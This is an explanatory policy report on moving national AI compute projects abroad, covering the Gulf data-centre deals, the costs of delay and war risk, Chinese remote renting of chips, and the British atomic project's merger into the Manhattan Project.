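# Relocating National AI Projects to Allied or Third-Country Territory

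## What it means to move a national AI project abroad

A national AI project aims to build the most advanced AI and is run, funded or treated as a strategic asset by a state. Private companies do much of this work, and their projects count as national once a government treats them as strategic assets. Relocating such a project means putting some or all of its computing in another country. In May 2025 President Donald Trump announced agreements to build advanced AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. The UAE campus is among the most ambitious attempts at relocation so far.

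The sponsor is the state behind the project, and the host is the state that provides the territory. A rival is any state with reason to copy, sabotage or strike the project. In the Gulf agreements, the United States is the sponsor and the two Gulf monarchies are the hosts. China and Iran are both rivals. China has the most to gain from copying American AI, and Iran has already fired on data centres in the region.

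Moving a national AI project abroad mostly means moving its compute, the specialised chips that run AI and the data centres that house them. Engineers measure a large site by its power draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). The chips are used for training, which builds a model, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. A finished model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

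Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that inference benefits from being near its users, because distance delays the answers, while training can happen almost anywhere with enough electricity. But even a site that only answers requests needs a copy of the model's weights, so a sponsor that keeps training at home and moves only inference abroad may still be sending the project's most valuable asset overseas.

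### Renting, building jointly and merging

A sponsor can rent capacity abroad, build a campus jointly with the host, or merge its project into an ally's. These options differ mainly in how much control the sponsor keeps and how easily it can leave.

Renting computing time abroad requires the least commitment, because a company can use a data centre on the host's territory while working from its own offices at home. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, remarked in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that people often forget AI chips, unlike missiles, can be used remotely. Hosted inference can also be small in scale. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a pilot in which OpenAI's models, running on chips in UAE data centres, help Abu Dhabi officials check food-import applications.

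In a joint campus, companies from both countries pay for, build and equip a large site together. The sponsor gets far more capacity than it could easily rent, but it can't take the buildings or the power supply home if relations worsen. Some cases fall between renting and a joint campus. Microsoft, for example, has committed $15.2 billion to the UAE since 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026). An American company that runs its own facilities has more control than a tenant but is still subject to the host's law.

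The most far-reaching option is a merger, in which the sponsor gives its scientists and knowledge to an ally's larger project in return for a share of the result. Britain did this in the Second World War, when its atomic bomb project, Tube Alloys, joined the American Manhattan Project. No AI project of comparable importance is publicly known to have done the same, so the wartime case has its own section below.

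### Power, distance and an ally's protection

The need for electricity best explains the current deals. Brookings describes American developers waiting years for a grid connection in some regions and facing local moratoriums on new data centres, while Gulf governments offer cheap energy, quick permits and sovereign wealth. Yet the same paper ranks the United States among the fastest countries for securing and connecting electricity to a new site, so the gain from moving abroad depends on which American and foreign sites are compared. Gulf power is also limited. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the Abu Dhabi campus, at full size, could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's present demand.

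Moving a project farther from a rival helps protect it when the sponsor's own territory is within the rival's easy reach. A more distant site may be out of range of the rival's shorter-range weapons, and its defenders get more warning of an attack. Distance does little against intercontinental missiles and nothing against hackers. For the United States, the Gulf projects reduce this protection, since Abu Dhabi is much closer to Iran than Texas is.

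An ally's protection can matter to a small sponsor that could not defend the project itself. The sponsor would rely on extended deterrence, in which a state tries to prevent attacks on an ally by threatening to respond as if it had been attacked itself. The Gulf arrangement again reverses the textbook one, because the sponsor protects the host. Brookings warns that clusters abroad could draw the United States into further security commitments to defend them.

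### Why a rival might attack at all

Distance and protection are worth having only if someone might attack. The best-known argument that someone would is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper considers how states would respond to a competitor racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The competitor could lose control of the system, which would endanger every other state, or keep control and perhaps gain lasting dominance over them. Both outcomes threaten the other states' survival, and sabotage is fairly easy, so the paper concludes that they will disable the project before it succeeds. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear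 doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The escalation they expect starts with espionage and moves to covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run. The later steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then physical strikes on data centres, which they think are probably unnecessary, and finally wider hostilities. They think building underground would offer little protection, because construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and a saboteur could still get in during the work.

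*Superintelligence Strategy* advises building data centres in remote places to keep cities out of the crossfire. Remoteness will not hide or save the data centre itself, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to easily spot a big project in the American desert. A rival that can't reach the data centre can also threaten something else the sponsor values. On this reasoning, a move abroad leaves the sponsor in the standoff but changes which attacks are easy. It may expose the project to another country's insiders, or make a strike an act against two states instead of one.

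The argument is a prediction based on incentives, and its reliability depends largely on whether the rival can tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary data centre. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar scenario, in which the standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has enough ability to sabotage it. A rival with poor visibility might hit a harmless site or miss the dangerous one.

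The history is mixed as well. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a real case of sabotage in which a computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. Washington seriously considered that attack but did not carry it out, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so the episode is at best a partial precedent. Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in March 2026 don't settle the matter either, since Iran was retaliating in a war, not trying to stop anyone's superintelligence. The claim that states *may* sabotage a dominant project seems sound, but it is much less certain that they will. A planner does better to treat sabotage as a serious risk that grows with the ambition of the training done on the site.

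### Where the compute sits and who runs it

Most of the world's AI compute has not been relocated. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, used customs records in *Geopolitics of AI* to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Its earlier estimate, as of May 2025, put the United States at about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large chip clusters and China at 15%. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) measures electrical capacity instead of chips and puts the American share slightly lower, at 9.2 of 13.8 GW, or 67%, in 2024. That share would rise to 73% by 2030 under the plans companies have disclosed. Few other countries are potential hosts. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) counts 32 countries with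 data centres suited to advanced AI.

AI compute located in one country may be owned by companies from another. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, some of it outside the United States. Data on who operates sites abroad are more useful for weighing a relocation. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which represented 48% of the investment value. For projects with reported AI uses, the shares were 27% and 56%. Companies from the host country accounted for 11% of the total value.

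Operators matter legally because a state can claim authority over its own companies wherever they work, as well as over what happens on its territory. A data centre in Paris with an American operator may therefore be subject to both French and American authority. Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could reach about 76% of the world's compute through its territory or its companies. They take 54% as the share on American soil and add 48% of the remaining 46%.

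That total needs some caution. The 54% describes the largest cloud companies' data centre capacity, not AI compute. Investment value is a rough stand-in for computing power, the count stops in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf agreements, and 36% of the value has no known operator. The 48% is more informative than the 76%, and it might well be too low, because American companies held about three-quarters of the value whose operator is known. A legal claim is also weaker than control, because a sponsor can order its own company to switch off a site abroad but can't order the host's police to let the engineers in.

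Richardson and colleagues also found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious trouble at 12% of the projects.

### The Gulf projects, announced and built

The UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi has a planned capacity of 5 GW, more than a third of the world's AI capacity in 2024 on the count above. Press reports often use the same name for the campus and its first phase, Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, from September 2026, distinguishes the two. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the campus, and Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. The American partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, and Japan's SoftBank is also involved. Nvidia supplies the AI chips. In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and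 to invest in data centres in the United States.

Loose use of the name also confuses the reported cost. Reuters gives $30 billion as the cost of the 1 GW cluster, while *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) reports a similar sum for the whole 5 GW. Both can't be right, and a buyer who uses the wrong capacity will misjudge the cost per gigawatt by a factor of five.

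Construction has reached only the first phase. Early in 2026 the contractor ALEC said it had put up the structures for the first 200 MW and was well into the mechanical and electrical work (Zawya, *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*). In May the UAE's ambassador to Washington said that a first batch of chips had arrived and that the 200 MW would come online "very soon" (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). A month later the expected date was the third quarter. In September Reuters still described the 200 MW as due in 2026, and noted that Emirati officials were redesigning the rest of the campus after the Iranian strikes. Other officials have promised 500 MW by the end of the year (Zawya, *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*, 2026), but the 200 MW figure is safer because the companies doing the work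 repeatedly cite it.

As of mid-November 2026, there seems to be no public confirmation that the campus is running. The OpenAI service that Stanciuc described does run on chips inside the UAE, but those could be in any of several data centres, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google all have facilities there. It is prudent to assume that the first 200 MW, a twenty-fifth of the campus, is close to completion and that the other 4.8 GW is still a plan. Forecasters also seem to discount the plan. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* projects that Britain will rank third in the world in 2030 with 1.4 GW, so its figure for the UAE can be no higher than that.

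The Saudi party is Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Nvidia announced in May 2025 that it would supply Humain with 18,000 GB300 chips as the start of a build-out of up to 500 MW over five years. In August 2026, Brookings still qualified both Gulf agreements with "if realized".

### Chinese computing in South-East Asia

Chinese companies have a different reason to compute abroad, a shortage of chips. American export controls keep the most advanced chips out of China, and domestic production is far from filling the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A data centre in Malaysia can buy chips that one in China can't, and Chinese customers can use them over the internet. Heim raised this possibility and said that the export rule he was discussing did not cover it.

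This is relocation by renting, and it differs from smuggling, in which the chips travel to China. Epoch AI found signs of smuggling in Malaysia, which recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China in 2024 and 2025, while China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia. Remote use leaves no such trace in customs data, and its scale is hard to establish. In the 775-project review, Chinese companies operated 6% of the projects outside China and 1% of the value. These low shares don't show that renting is rare, because Richardson and colleagues recorded who owned, funded, supplied and operated the sites, not who rented time on the chips.

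A Chinese tenant gets the hardware, but on worse terms than an American company gets in Abu Dhabi. Beijing cannot command the host. The chips are also very likely American designs, so the United States, China's main rival, can cut off the supply. The chips were American designs in every AI project in the review for which Richardson and colleagues could identify them.

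## Working out what the move gains in time, power and money

The most detailed public estimate of what a data centre gains from its location is *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. It models the finances of a single data centre and compares its value in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the paper's model, the opening date matters more to the owner than the price of electricity. In the default case, a site in the UAE is worth the most, 3.5% more than the same site in the United States, which comes second.

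The three researchers want democracies to build mostly with one another and warn against relying on the Gulf, so this ranking goes against their own preference. But the 3.5% lead is small. A delay at home would more than double it, and a war in the Gulf could eliminate it.

### How the model works

The modeled site has a capacity of 100 MW, uses Nvidia's GB200 chips and belongs to a large technology company that pays for it with its own cash. Companies now train their most advanced models on much bigger clusters, the largest of which had reached about 1 GW by March 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect similar results at that size, because chips and most of the building work cost roughly the same per megawatt.

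The cost estimate covers chips, construction, cooling, electricity, staff and taxes. The income estimate assumes that the owner can rent out each chip for $10 an hour at first, keeps the chips busy 70% of the time and replaces them every four years. Rents fall as newer chips appear, so the site's earnings could drop from nearly $200 million a month when it first runs at full capacity to tens of millions before the owner replaces the chips.

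The calculation covers twelve years of operation plus a terminal value, an estimate of what the business would still be worth at the end. Money that arrives later is discounted by 6% a year after inflation, roughly what capital costs a big technology company. The total is the site's life-cycle value, about $10 billion in the United States.

The estimates measure build time as time to power, the time from a project's approval to its first running chips. Each estimate averages two cases, one in which the owner waits for a grid connection and one in which the owner runs gas turbines on the site until the connection is ready. The averages are 22 months for the UAE, 24 for the United States, 34 for the United Kingdom, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany. They exclude the early search for a site and its permits, and the year or so that a site needs to reach full capacity.

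These times are among the weaker inputs. For the United States, the researchers had start dates for 20 large sites in Epoch AI's database. Those sites took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. The researchers raised both averages by five months, to 18 and 30, because the database may favour fast projects and the queues have grown since. The UAE figure rests largely on one project, Stargate UAE, which had not yet opened. The UAE's two-month lead depends on the five months added to the American averages. Without them, the American figure would be 19 months and the United States would be the faster builder.

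The model also assumes that a chip earns the same rent everywhere. When the researchers checked this against the prices that Google and Amazon charge for an older generation of chips, prices in most of the ten countries fell within a 10% band. Differences within that band still matter, because 5% more revenue raises the value of a site by about 8.5%. At that ratio, a UAE site that had to rent out its chips for 2% less than an American one would lose its whole lead.

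### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues changed one input at a time for the American site and recorded how much of its $10 billion disappeared.

| Change to the American site | Loss of life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity costs double | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
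| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, partly passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Extra cooling in a hot climate | $60 million |

Most of the $543 million follows from the 6% discount rate. A year's delay postpones the whole $10 billion, which reduces its value to $10 billion divided by 1.06, or $9.43 billion. The loss is about $570 million, close to the modelled figure.

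The cost of delay therefore depends on how profitable the site is. A site worth half as much would lose about half as much from the same delay, but its electricity bill would be the same. By rough arithmetic, a year's delay would cost as much as doubled electricity prices if the site were worth about $8 billion, and a fall in rents of a little over a tenth would reduce its value to that level. So time matters more than power prices while demand for AI chips is strong. This becomes doubtful if rents fall sharply, although doubled electricity prices are an extreme assumption, and realistic differences between countries would usually cost less.

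The delay figures are also uneven. Two six-month delays would cost $706 million, but a single one-year delay costs $543 million. This is because the model discounts money in whole years, so a longer delay can push the chip purchase into the next year and make the chips look cheaper. A year's delay probably costs between $540 million and $700 million.

A company that trains its own models on the site would lose more than rent, because its competitors would have better models sooner and could use them to build the next ones. The $543 million excludes this loss, which may be the largest one for a state that regards the project as strategic. Nobody seems to have a credible estimate of it.

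### Cheap electricity and available electricity

A site that draws 100 MW all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours. At the model's American price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $66 million a year, or ten days of revenue at the opening rate. Most of the cost is chips and other computing equipment. Bank of America puts their share at about 80% of the cost of building an AI data centre, and Epoch AI, whose breakdown the model uses, puts it at around 70%. Equipment prices are similar worldwide, so cheap land, labour or power in a host country affects only a small part of the total.

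GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, compared the cost of building and running a 100 MW site in the two countries and found the totals similar. It calls its estimates provisional because no site of that size existed in the UAE when it made them.

The Gulf's supporters put more weight on energy. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) lists energy, capital and geography as the Gulf's three lasting advantages, and describes its energy as the cheapest and most abundant in the world. The abundance matters more than the price. A Wall Street analyst told the Carnegie researchers that anyone with power ready to plug chips into would find customers "whatever the power costs".

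The UAE had electricity available early because it had built the Barakah nuclear plant for reasons unrelated to AI. Khaleej Times' *How Barakah nuclear plant gave UAE a head start* (2026) traces the decision to a 2007 study, which projected that the country would need about 40,000 MW by 2020 and would have only half of that. The plant's four reactors now generate about 40 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, a quarter of the country's needs. Talal Al Kaissi, an executive at G42, says that a nuclear programme started only when the campus was proposed would have taken more than ten years to supply it.

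That head start won't cover the whole campus. Running at its full 5 GW all year, the campus would use about 44 TWh, more than Barakah's entire output, which existing customers already consume. The first 200 MW would use less than 2 TWh a year. The UAE can therefore power the first phases quickly, but the later ones need new power plants, just as they would in Texas.

### A late site at home and a site in Abu Dhabi

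Suppose a sponsor can build 100 MW either in the United States, where it expects a year's delay on top of the usual 24 months, or in the UAE at the usual speed. The American site would be worth $10 billion if finished on time, but the delay reduces its value by $543 million, to $9.46 billion. The UAE site is worth 3.5% more than an on-time American site, or $10.35 billion, so the move gains about $890 million.

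If the American site would have opened on time, the gain is only $350 million. More than half of the $890 million comes from avoiding a delay there, so a sponsor should check how likely that delay is before crediting the gain to the host.

Only about $120 million of the $350 million comes from speed, if a two-month lead is valued at the model's rate for a three-month delay. The rest must come mostly from costs and taxes, which are easier for other countries to match. India is already trying. It has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign data-centre operators, which could be worth more than $500 million to a 100 MW site. The default ranking places India fifth, but it excludes the tax holiday because India had not yet put it into effect. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that, on optimistic assumptions, the tax holiday could lift India above the United States.

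For a 1 GW cluster, ten times the size, these gains would be about ten times larger, at $3.5 billion compared with a prompt home site and $8.9 billion compared with a late one. This assumes the host can deliver ten times the power just as quickly, which the model does not test.

### Adding a war to the calculation

The default case ignores the war with Iran, so Phillips-Robins and colleagues added two scenarios for it, which they warn are highly uncertain. In a short war, construction takes six months longer, shipping problems add 10% to building costs (excluding computing equipment), and war insurance costs 0.5% of the site's capital cost each year. In a prolonged war, the delay is a year, building costs rise by 20% and insurance costs 1%. The UAE site is worth 1.7% less than an American one in the short war and 7.8% less in the prolonged one, which puts the UAE sixth of the ten countries.

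The table compares each case with an American site that opens on time, worth $10 billion, and with one that opens a year late, worth $9.46 billion.

| UAE site | Value | Against a prompt American site | Against a late American site |
|---|---|---|---|
| No war effects | $10.35 billion | $350 million ahead | $890 million ahead |
| Short war | $9.83 billion | $170 million behind | $370 million ahead |
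| Prolonged war | $9.22 billion | $780 million behind | $240 million behind |

A sponsor can use these figures to make a rough estimate of how likely a prolonged war must be before the move loses money on average. Assuming the only possible outcomes are no war effects and a prolonged war, that threshold is about 31% if the American site would open on time and about 79% if it would open a year late. The real thresholds are lower because these estimates leave out the destruction of the site, the theft of model weights and a break with the host.

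Delay accounts for less of the loss here than elsewhere in the model. A prolonged war costs the UAE site about $1.1 billion compared with no war. Roughly half of that comes from a year's delay, and the rest from insurance and higher construction costs. An eighteen-month delay with no other war costs would drop the UAE only to fourth place in the rankings.

Insurance may be the least reliable part of the scenarios. Many commercial policies exclude armed conflict, so the owner needs separate war cover. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. The rate therefore rose from about 0.26% to 5%, which is five times the premium in the prolonged-war scenario.

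Soliman puts the cost of a gigawatt at $30 billion to $50 billion, so a 100 MW site would cost around $4 billion. Insuring all of it at 5% would cost $200 million, and if the owner had to pay that every year, two years of cover would cost more than the UAE's entire cost advantage. The 5% rate probably reflects the panic of the first weeks, and insurers also cut how much they would cover. A rich company might choose to carry the risk itself, but a sponsor shouldn't assume a 1% rate without a written quote.

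The assumed delays look too long for the part of the Abu Dhabi campus that was already under construction. In El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, an executive at a state-owned AI company says that work on Stargate UAE never stopped. The executive has an interest in saying so, but the contractor's progress reports support the claim. If the first 200 MW open by the end of 2026, they will have taken about 19 months from the announcement, compared with 22 in the model.

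The later phases are more exposed to delay. Reuters reported that officials would probably break up the single campus into sites spread across the country and were considering putting some of them underground. It could not establish how this would affect cost or timing. If underground construction takes three to five times as long, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, the buried sites would lose far more time than the prolonged-war scenario allows for.

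### Queues and opposition in the United States

In 2023, new power plants in the United States took an average of five years to connect to the grid, up from less than two years between 2000 and 2007. A data centre may get its own connection sooner, but it still needs enough plants running to supply it. Large transformers, which the grid needs to change voltage, take more than two years to arrive on average and sometimes five. In the UAE, by contrast, officials can order state-owned utilities to prioritise AI.

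American developers get around the queue by generating power on site, which explains the 13-month average in Epoch AI's data. This works for a few hundred megawatts, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that it can supply a gigawatt. The equipment is also running short. GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, has sold its output through 2028. The queue is therefore a bigger obstacle to the largest training campuses than to a 100 MW site that only answers requests.

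The best American projects have still been faster than the one in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had its first 147 MW powered up in thirteen months, and the state approved its gas turbines eleven days after the application. In Indiana, Amazon brought nearly 500 MW online for the AI company Anthropic within eighteen months. By mid-November 2026, the 200 MW in Abu Dhabi had also taken eighteen months, without a confirmed opening. The average American site may be slower than one in the Gulf, but a sponsor with access to a good site in Texas or Indiana gains no time by moving abroad.

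Public opposition could change that. Polls show that data centres are unpopular, mostly because people fear higher electricity bills and losing jobs to AI. Some localities already have moratoriums, and by June 2026 legislators in several states, including Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, had proposed bills to block new data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a national moratorium. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the broadest of these efforts are unlikely to succeed.

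A local ban usually delays a developer while it finds another county or state. A national ban would leave it nowhere in the country to build, and each month the ban lasted would make a site abroad more valuable. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a national ban, but a sponsor can test its plan against delays of one year and 18 months, since the model estimates the cost of both.

Projects could also avoid American delays by moving to countries outside the Gulf. With a year's delay, the United States falls to fifth place, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A late American site is therefore worth less than one finished on time in Finland or Canada, neither of which is near Iran. The UAE site is worth more than either if there is no war, but even the short-war scenario would remove much of that advantage, and possibly all of it.

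Some of the missing electricity may also be available at home. The International Energy Agency estimates that the American and European grids could take about 110 GW of new data centres if those sites cut their demand 1% of the time. Operators could do this with batteries or by moving work to quieter hours, which is easier with a training run than with a service whose users are waiting. Many requests in the queue are also speculative. Industry insiders say two-thirds of them are withdrawn when the grid operator asks for money.

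The Gulf could meet only part of AI's demand for power. Epoch AI expects AI data centres to draw more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030. Running 100 GW all year would take about 880 TWh, more than the roughly 800 TWh that the Gulf countries together generated in 2023.

### Gulf money

A sponsor's companies may also move because the host pays. Soliman argues that only Gulf governments are paying $30 billion to $50 billion to build a single gigawatt. Their funds can wait decades for a return, and in many of the agreements the Gulf side supplies the capital, which relieves the American companies of much of the risk. The model leaves out this benefit because it assumes that the owner pays out of its own profits.

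The value of the benefit depends on the company. The American technology giants can pay for a great deal themselves. Morgan Stanley expects their own cash to cover about half of the $2.9 trillion it thinks companies will spend on data centres through 2029. Oracle, by contrast, has financed its data centres mainly with debt, and OpenAI relies on investors and partners for its computing. For these two companies, whether a site goes ahead may depend on the host's money.

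Soliman argues that Gulf capital won't flee, citing Ukraine, South Korea and Taiwan, which all built up strategic industries under threat of attack. These cases show that a threatened government often invests more in its own industry. They are weaker evidence about foreign companies, whose shareholders can invest elsewhere. Soliman concedes that some American companies have adopted a wait-and-see attitude since the strikes. Brookfield Asset Management, however, has confirmed that its $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund will go ahead.

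Gulf money can also be spent outside the Gulf. The UAE's chip deal already includes investment in American data centres, and the country's ambassador says it has committed $1.4 trillion to the United States over the next decade, according to Khaleej Times. A sponsor that mainly wants capital can offer chip exports in exchange for it and keep its most sensitive computing at home.

### Gains that only inference gets

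Moving a project abroad can help both training and inference by speeding up construction, providing power and host-country capital, and avoiding opposition at home. Power matters more for training, because the largest models need far more of it in one place. Soliman associates a 500 MW campus with regional inference and a 5 GW one with training the most advanced models. Delay also sets a developer back more in training, since each model helps to produce the next.

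Closeness to users helps only inference. Soliman points out that the Gulf is about 2,000 kilometres from Mumbai, while Virginia is about 13,000. A request from South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds round trip to a Gulf data centre and 150 to 200 milliseconds to the American east coast. Emirati officials hope to use this proximity to serve about half the world's population from Abu Dhabi.

The extra delay hardly matters for most present uses, because a chatbot takes seconds to write its answer and a tenth of a second more is hard to notice. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect it to matter more for self-driving cars, industrial robots and live translation. The Gulf would still be too far from users in East Asia and Oceania, who would need sites closer to them.

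Privacy and data laws in many countries also require companies to process some information domestically. These rules mostly affect inference, because that is when customers' records pass through the system. A data centre in Abu Dhabi can satisfy Emirati rules for Emirati customers, but it cannot process records that a bank in India or a hospital in France must by law keep in its own country.

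## Joining an ally's project: Tube Alloys and the Manhattan Project

A sponsor that merges its project into an ally's, as Britain did in the Second World War, gets back only what the ally is willing to share. In 1941 British scientists probably knew more than anyone else about how to make an atomic bomb. They then helped the United States build one, but in August 1946 an American law made it a crime to share much of the resulting knowledge with them.

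Britain lost much of its influence because it negotiated only after the Americans no longer needed its help. It lost most of what remained because the agreement depended on the word of Roosevelt, who died in April 1945, and Churchill, who lost an election three months later.

### How Britain came to lead

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only 1 to 10 kg of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. Other physicists had assumed that a bomb would need tons. The government responded to the calculation by setting up the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists, to find out whether a bomb was practical.

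Some of Britain's lead came from France. Early in 1940, French agents had brought about 185 kg of heavy water, almost the entire world supply, out of Norway. Heavy water helps sustain a chain reaction by slowing the neutrons that split uranium atoms. When France fell in June, the physicists Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski escaped from Bordeaux by ship with the heavy water and continued their experiments in Cambridge. Much of the French project had moved abroad, but the team no longer had a government at home that could bargain for France's share of the results.

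The MAUD Committee reported in July 1941 that a bomb was possible, perhaps within two years, but that it might need more resources than Britain had. Churchill had already decided to go ahead. The new organisation was given a deliberately dull name, Tube Alloys, with Sir John Anderson as the responsible minister and Wallace Akers, from the chemical company ICI, as director.

The Americans took longer to see the importance of the British work. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from Birmingham, flew to the United States in August 1941 and discovered that Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, had locked the British reports in his safe. Oliphant told American scientists that a bomb would cost $25 million and that Britain lacked the money and manpower, so the Americans would have to build it. Vannevar Bush, who directed the American government's wartime research, received the final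 MAUD report on 3 October and met President Roosevelt six days later.

### The offer Britain let pass

On 11 October Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that the two countries' efforts might be "coordinated or even jointly conducted". Churchill did not reply until December, and then gave only a general assurance that he was willing to collaborate. British officials doubted that the Americans could keep the secret, although John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in London, had already given Moscow the MAUD report. They also feared that the United States would withdraw from world affairs after the war and leave Britain to face the Soviet Union alone. They accepted that the full-scale plants would have to be in America, but they kept the two programmes separate.

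Graham Farmelo's *Churchill's Bomb* (2013) treats this as a great missed opportunity. Roosevelt's letter invited talks but set no terms, so it is impossible to know whether an equal partnership would have followed. But Britain never again had so much to offer, because the Americans had just learned from British work that a bomb was feasible and had not yet spent much money on one.

That changed within months. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and in March 1942 Bush wrote in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* that he had speeded up the work in every way possible. By June the Americans had planned an $85 million programme for the coming year, more than three times what Oliphant had expected the whole bomb to cost.

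Margaret Gowing's official history, *Britain and Atomic Energy 1939–1945* (1964), records that Anderson warned Churchill in July 1942 that Britain's pioneering work was a "dwindling asset" and that the two projects should merge while Britain still had something to contribute. Churchill thought he had already settled the matter with Roosevelt in June at the president's home in Hyde Park, New York. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the visit, no official record of their conversations has been found. British officials therefore had nothing in writing to show the Americans who ran the project.

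### The Americans stop sharing

By the end of 1942 the Americans were ready to build factories to make uranium-235 and plutonium, another bomb material, which a reactor produces from ordinary uranium. Bush's committee put the cost of the whole programme, including these plants, at about $400 million in the *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), which the National Security Archive has published. The committee also reported the first controlled chain reaction and asked for clear instructions on what to tell the British.

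James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's close colleague, had given his own answer the day before in a letter that Wellerstein (2012) summarises in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*. Conant held that the only reason for allies to share military secrets is to help win the war they are fighting. Britain was not producing bomb material, so telling it how would not help. He also considered plutonium an American invention and thought secrets would be easier to keep if fewer people had them. He expected the British to be displeased. Canada might withhold heavy water, which would be annoying, or uranium ore, which worried him more, but he recommended restricting the exchange anyway.

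This argument was strong as long as only the war mattered. It left out Britain's earlier help because that help would not make the bomb arrive any sooner. Wellerstein adds that Bush and Conant suspected the British of wanting the information for scientific and commercial prestige after the war.

In January 1943 the Americans announced that they would share only what Britain could use in the current war. A month later Churchill complained, in *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)*, that the American War Department wanted news of British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs". The State Department's *List of papers* for those months suggests that the British thought the matter more urgent than the Americans did. Between 16 February and 14 April, Churchill and the British ambassador sent five messages about it. Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's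 closest adviser, asked for details once and promised twice that a reply was coming.

Britain could not credibly threaten to build the bomb alone. Gowing describes British estimates that an independent project would need about 20,000 workers and that a plutonium reactor, which would have to be in Canada, could take five years. The project would have taken skilled people and steel from the rest of the war effort and probably finished too late to affect the war in Europe.

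Churchill's personal influence with Roosevelt secured American cooperation when British science no longer could. He pressed the president again in Washington in May, and in August the two men signed an agreement. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), this was the third time they had agreed that the United States would share its atomic research with Britain.

### The terms agreed at Quebec

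Roosevelt and Churchill opened the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) by justifying the merger as a war measure. They argued that pooling British and American expertise would produce a bomb sooner, and that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste resources. The United States would therefore bear far more of the cost. The two leaders then made five promises.

| Clause | Promise | What became of it |
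|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither country will use the bomb against the other | Lapsed with the agreement in January 1948 |
| 2 | Neither will use it against anyone else without the other's consent | Britain consented to its use against Japan in July 1945 and lost this veto in 1948 |
| 3 | Neither will give information to anyone else without the other's consent | Caused trouble over Britain's French scientists, then lapsed in 1948 |
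| 4 | The American president will set the terms on which Britain shares in post-war industrial and commercial benefits | Lapsed in 1948 |
| 5 | A joint committee will oversee the work, with rules for exchanging information | The committee continued after 1948 under narrower rules |

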